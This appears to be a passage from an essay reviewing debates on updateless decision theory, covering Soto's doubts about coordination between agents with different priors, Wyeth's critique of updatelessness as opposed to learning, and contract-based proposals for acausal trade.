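All these proposals try to improve a single agent's prior. In 2024 Soto argued that updatelessness doesn't solve most problems between agents either, because two agents may have very different priors. His argument goes against a common hope that superintelligent AIs will cooperate simply by being updateless.

Suppose each driver in a game of Chicken loses 10 in a crash and 1 by swerving, and thinks the other has only a 5% chance of going straight. Each expects to lose only 0.5 on average by going straight, so both commit to it and lose 10. Each might have learned the other's intentions in time to swerve, but neither had left itself free to do so.

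Knowing in advance what each piece of information was for would help. If a digit of pi were useful only for answering a question on a television quiz, you could resolve to calculate it when the host asked, answer, and forget it before meeting Omega. But Soto points out that real agents rarely know which situations they will face.

Soto also doubts that highly updateless agents would last, and compares them to gamblers who maximise expected wealth. If a bet returns three times the stake half the time and nothing otherwise, someone who stakes everything ten times ends with about 58 times their money on average, but has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of ending with nothing. Someone who stakes a quarter of their money each time has about 1.8 times as much after five wins and five losses. An agent that stakes everything on its prior may be more like the first gambler. But agents that update may lose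 their resources to others who exploit them, and Soto doesn't know which effect is stronger. He thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent AIs would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and avoid rushing into commitments.

Yudkowsky replied that information never harms an updateless agent. He added that learning something should hurt a rational agent only if someone goes out of their way to punish it for learning, and that the punisher should lose by doing so. This is a good defence of an agent whose prior covers everything that matters. It doesn't help closed-minded Alice, who drives into a crazy predictor because her prior left it out, or two drivers with incompatible priors, neither of whom is punishing anyone.

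Others looked for ways to coordinate despite this. One reader suggested that each agent could do its part of a joint plan once it was confident that the rest would do theirs. Soto considered this one of the more hopeful ideas, but an agent has to think about the others to gain that confidence, and an agent in a race to commit may be afraid to think about them. Another reader concluded that people want something from decision theory that is possible only with one player, and that no theory will reduce games with several players to that case. Soto largely agreed, though he thought practical remedies might nearly eliminate the problem.

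An exchange in the same thread showed that an agent can keep to all its plans without being reflectively consistent. Soto had written that the standard theories are unstable, because agents who follow them want to commit to paying and then don't pay. A reader objected that a sophisticated planner foresees that he won't pay, so he never makes a plan he fails to follow. Dai replied that such a planner would still turn himself into a payer before the toss if he could.

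### Consistency against learning

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student who works on the theory of universal prediction, argued in 2025 that updateless theories take a reasonable demand for consistency too far. Bayesian reasoners must keep their beliefs consistent with one another and over time, which is safe because people with sensible priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates. An updateless agent doesn't benefit from this agreement, because it keeps following the policy that looked best under its prior even after the evidence has shown that the prior was wrong. If the agent is also updateless about mathematics, it might follow a foolish strategy forever because it once got a calculation wrong.

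Wyeth also found no agreement about how far back an agent should go. Some defenders would go back to before the agent existed, since another agent may have studied its code before deciding whether to create it. At that point, the agent would know nothing about the universe except what it could work out by pure reason.

One reader answered that going so far back makes sense if every mathematically possible universe exists. A short program can run all possible programs in turn, so the whole collection may be simpler than any one universe in it, and an agent should give it some weight. The worlds an agent has ruled out for itself would then be real places. Wyeth replied that measuring simplicity by program length already assumes much of the conclusion. He gave these hypotheses about a one in three chance, but expected a superintelligence to see that taking them seriously was a mistake. Even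 if the reader is right, the argument supports paying only for ordinary coins, because the coin landed heads in some possible universe, while pi has the same digits in all of them.

Wyeth prefers an agent that starts with evidential decision theory and uses everything it currently knows to decide what to turn itself into. Like the causal refuser that can rewrite its own code, it would pay Omega only in future muggings. It isn't reflectively consistent at the start, because it expects to replace itself. Wyeth concedes that an agent that could change itself as soon as it was created would know hardly more than a UDT agent. He hopes it would have to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to change, and would know more by then.

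A reader pointed to work by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane that measures how inconsistent a reasoner's beliefs are and shows that Bayesian updating can reduce the inconsistency. This suggests that learning and consistency don't always conflict. Wyeth found the idea promising but incomplete, because the method requires the reasoner to already have consistent beliefs about how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. It works for estimating a mathematical constant by random sampling, but not for the more powerful ways of learning mathematics.

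Another reader proposed treating the ignorant early agent and the well-informed later one as two different agents, perhaps with different preferences. The later agent decides when to take the earlier one's advice. This removes the worry about following a foolish strategy forever, but the later agent now needs its own reason to pay Omega when it knows the coin landed tails, and people who refuse to pay have always denied that there is one.

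### Contracts that agents choose to follow

The discussion continued in March 2026 with an essay on acausal trade, which is cooperation between parties who can't communicate and must rely on reasoning about each other. One reader argued that updateless policy selection is the best way to use coordination that already exists, for example between an agent's possible selves, but that it doesn't help agents start coordinating if they have never considered each other.

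For this purpose, the reader suggested a contract, which is a program that several agents allow to influence their decisions. Each agent decides by its own values whether to sign, usually without knowing what the contract will require of it. Signing is a kind of update, because the agent starts taking into account a calculation it had ignored. The contract can then be updateless on behalf of everyone who signed, choosing one policy for all their situations.

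As in the two-stage designs, an agent hands control to a program whose actions it can't foresee. But the agent can sign a contract at any time, so it doesn't have to choose while it knows almost nothing. In exchange, it gives up the assurance that its earliest self would have approved. The proposal doesn't specify how an agent should choose between contracts, and a critic of the essay thought that acausal trade in general offers no way to do this, because there are far too many possible partners to consider, they want incompatible things, and an agent with no evidence about any of them can't tell which ones to please.
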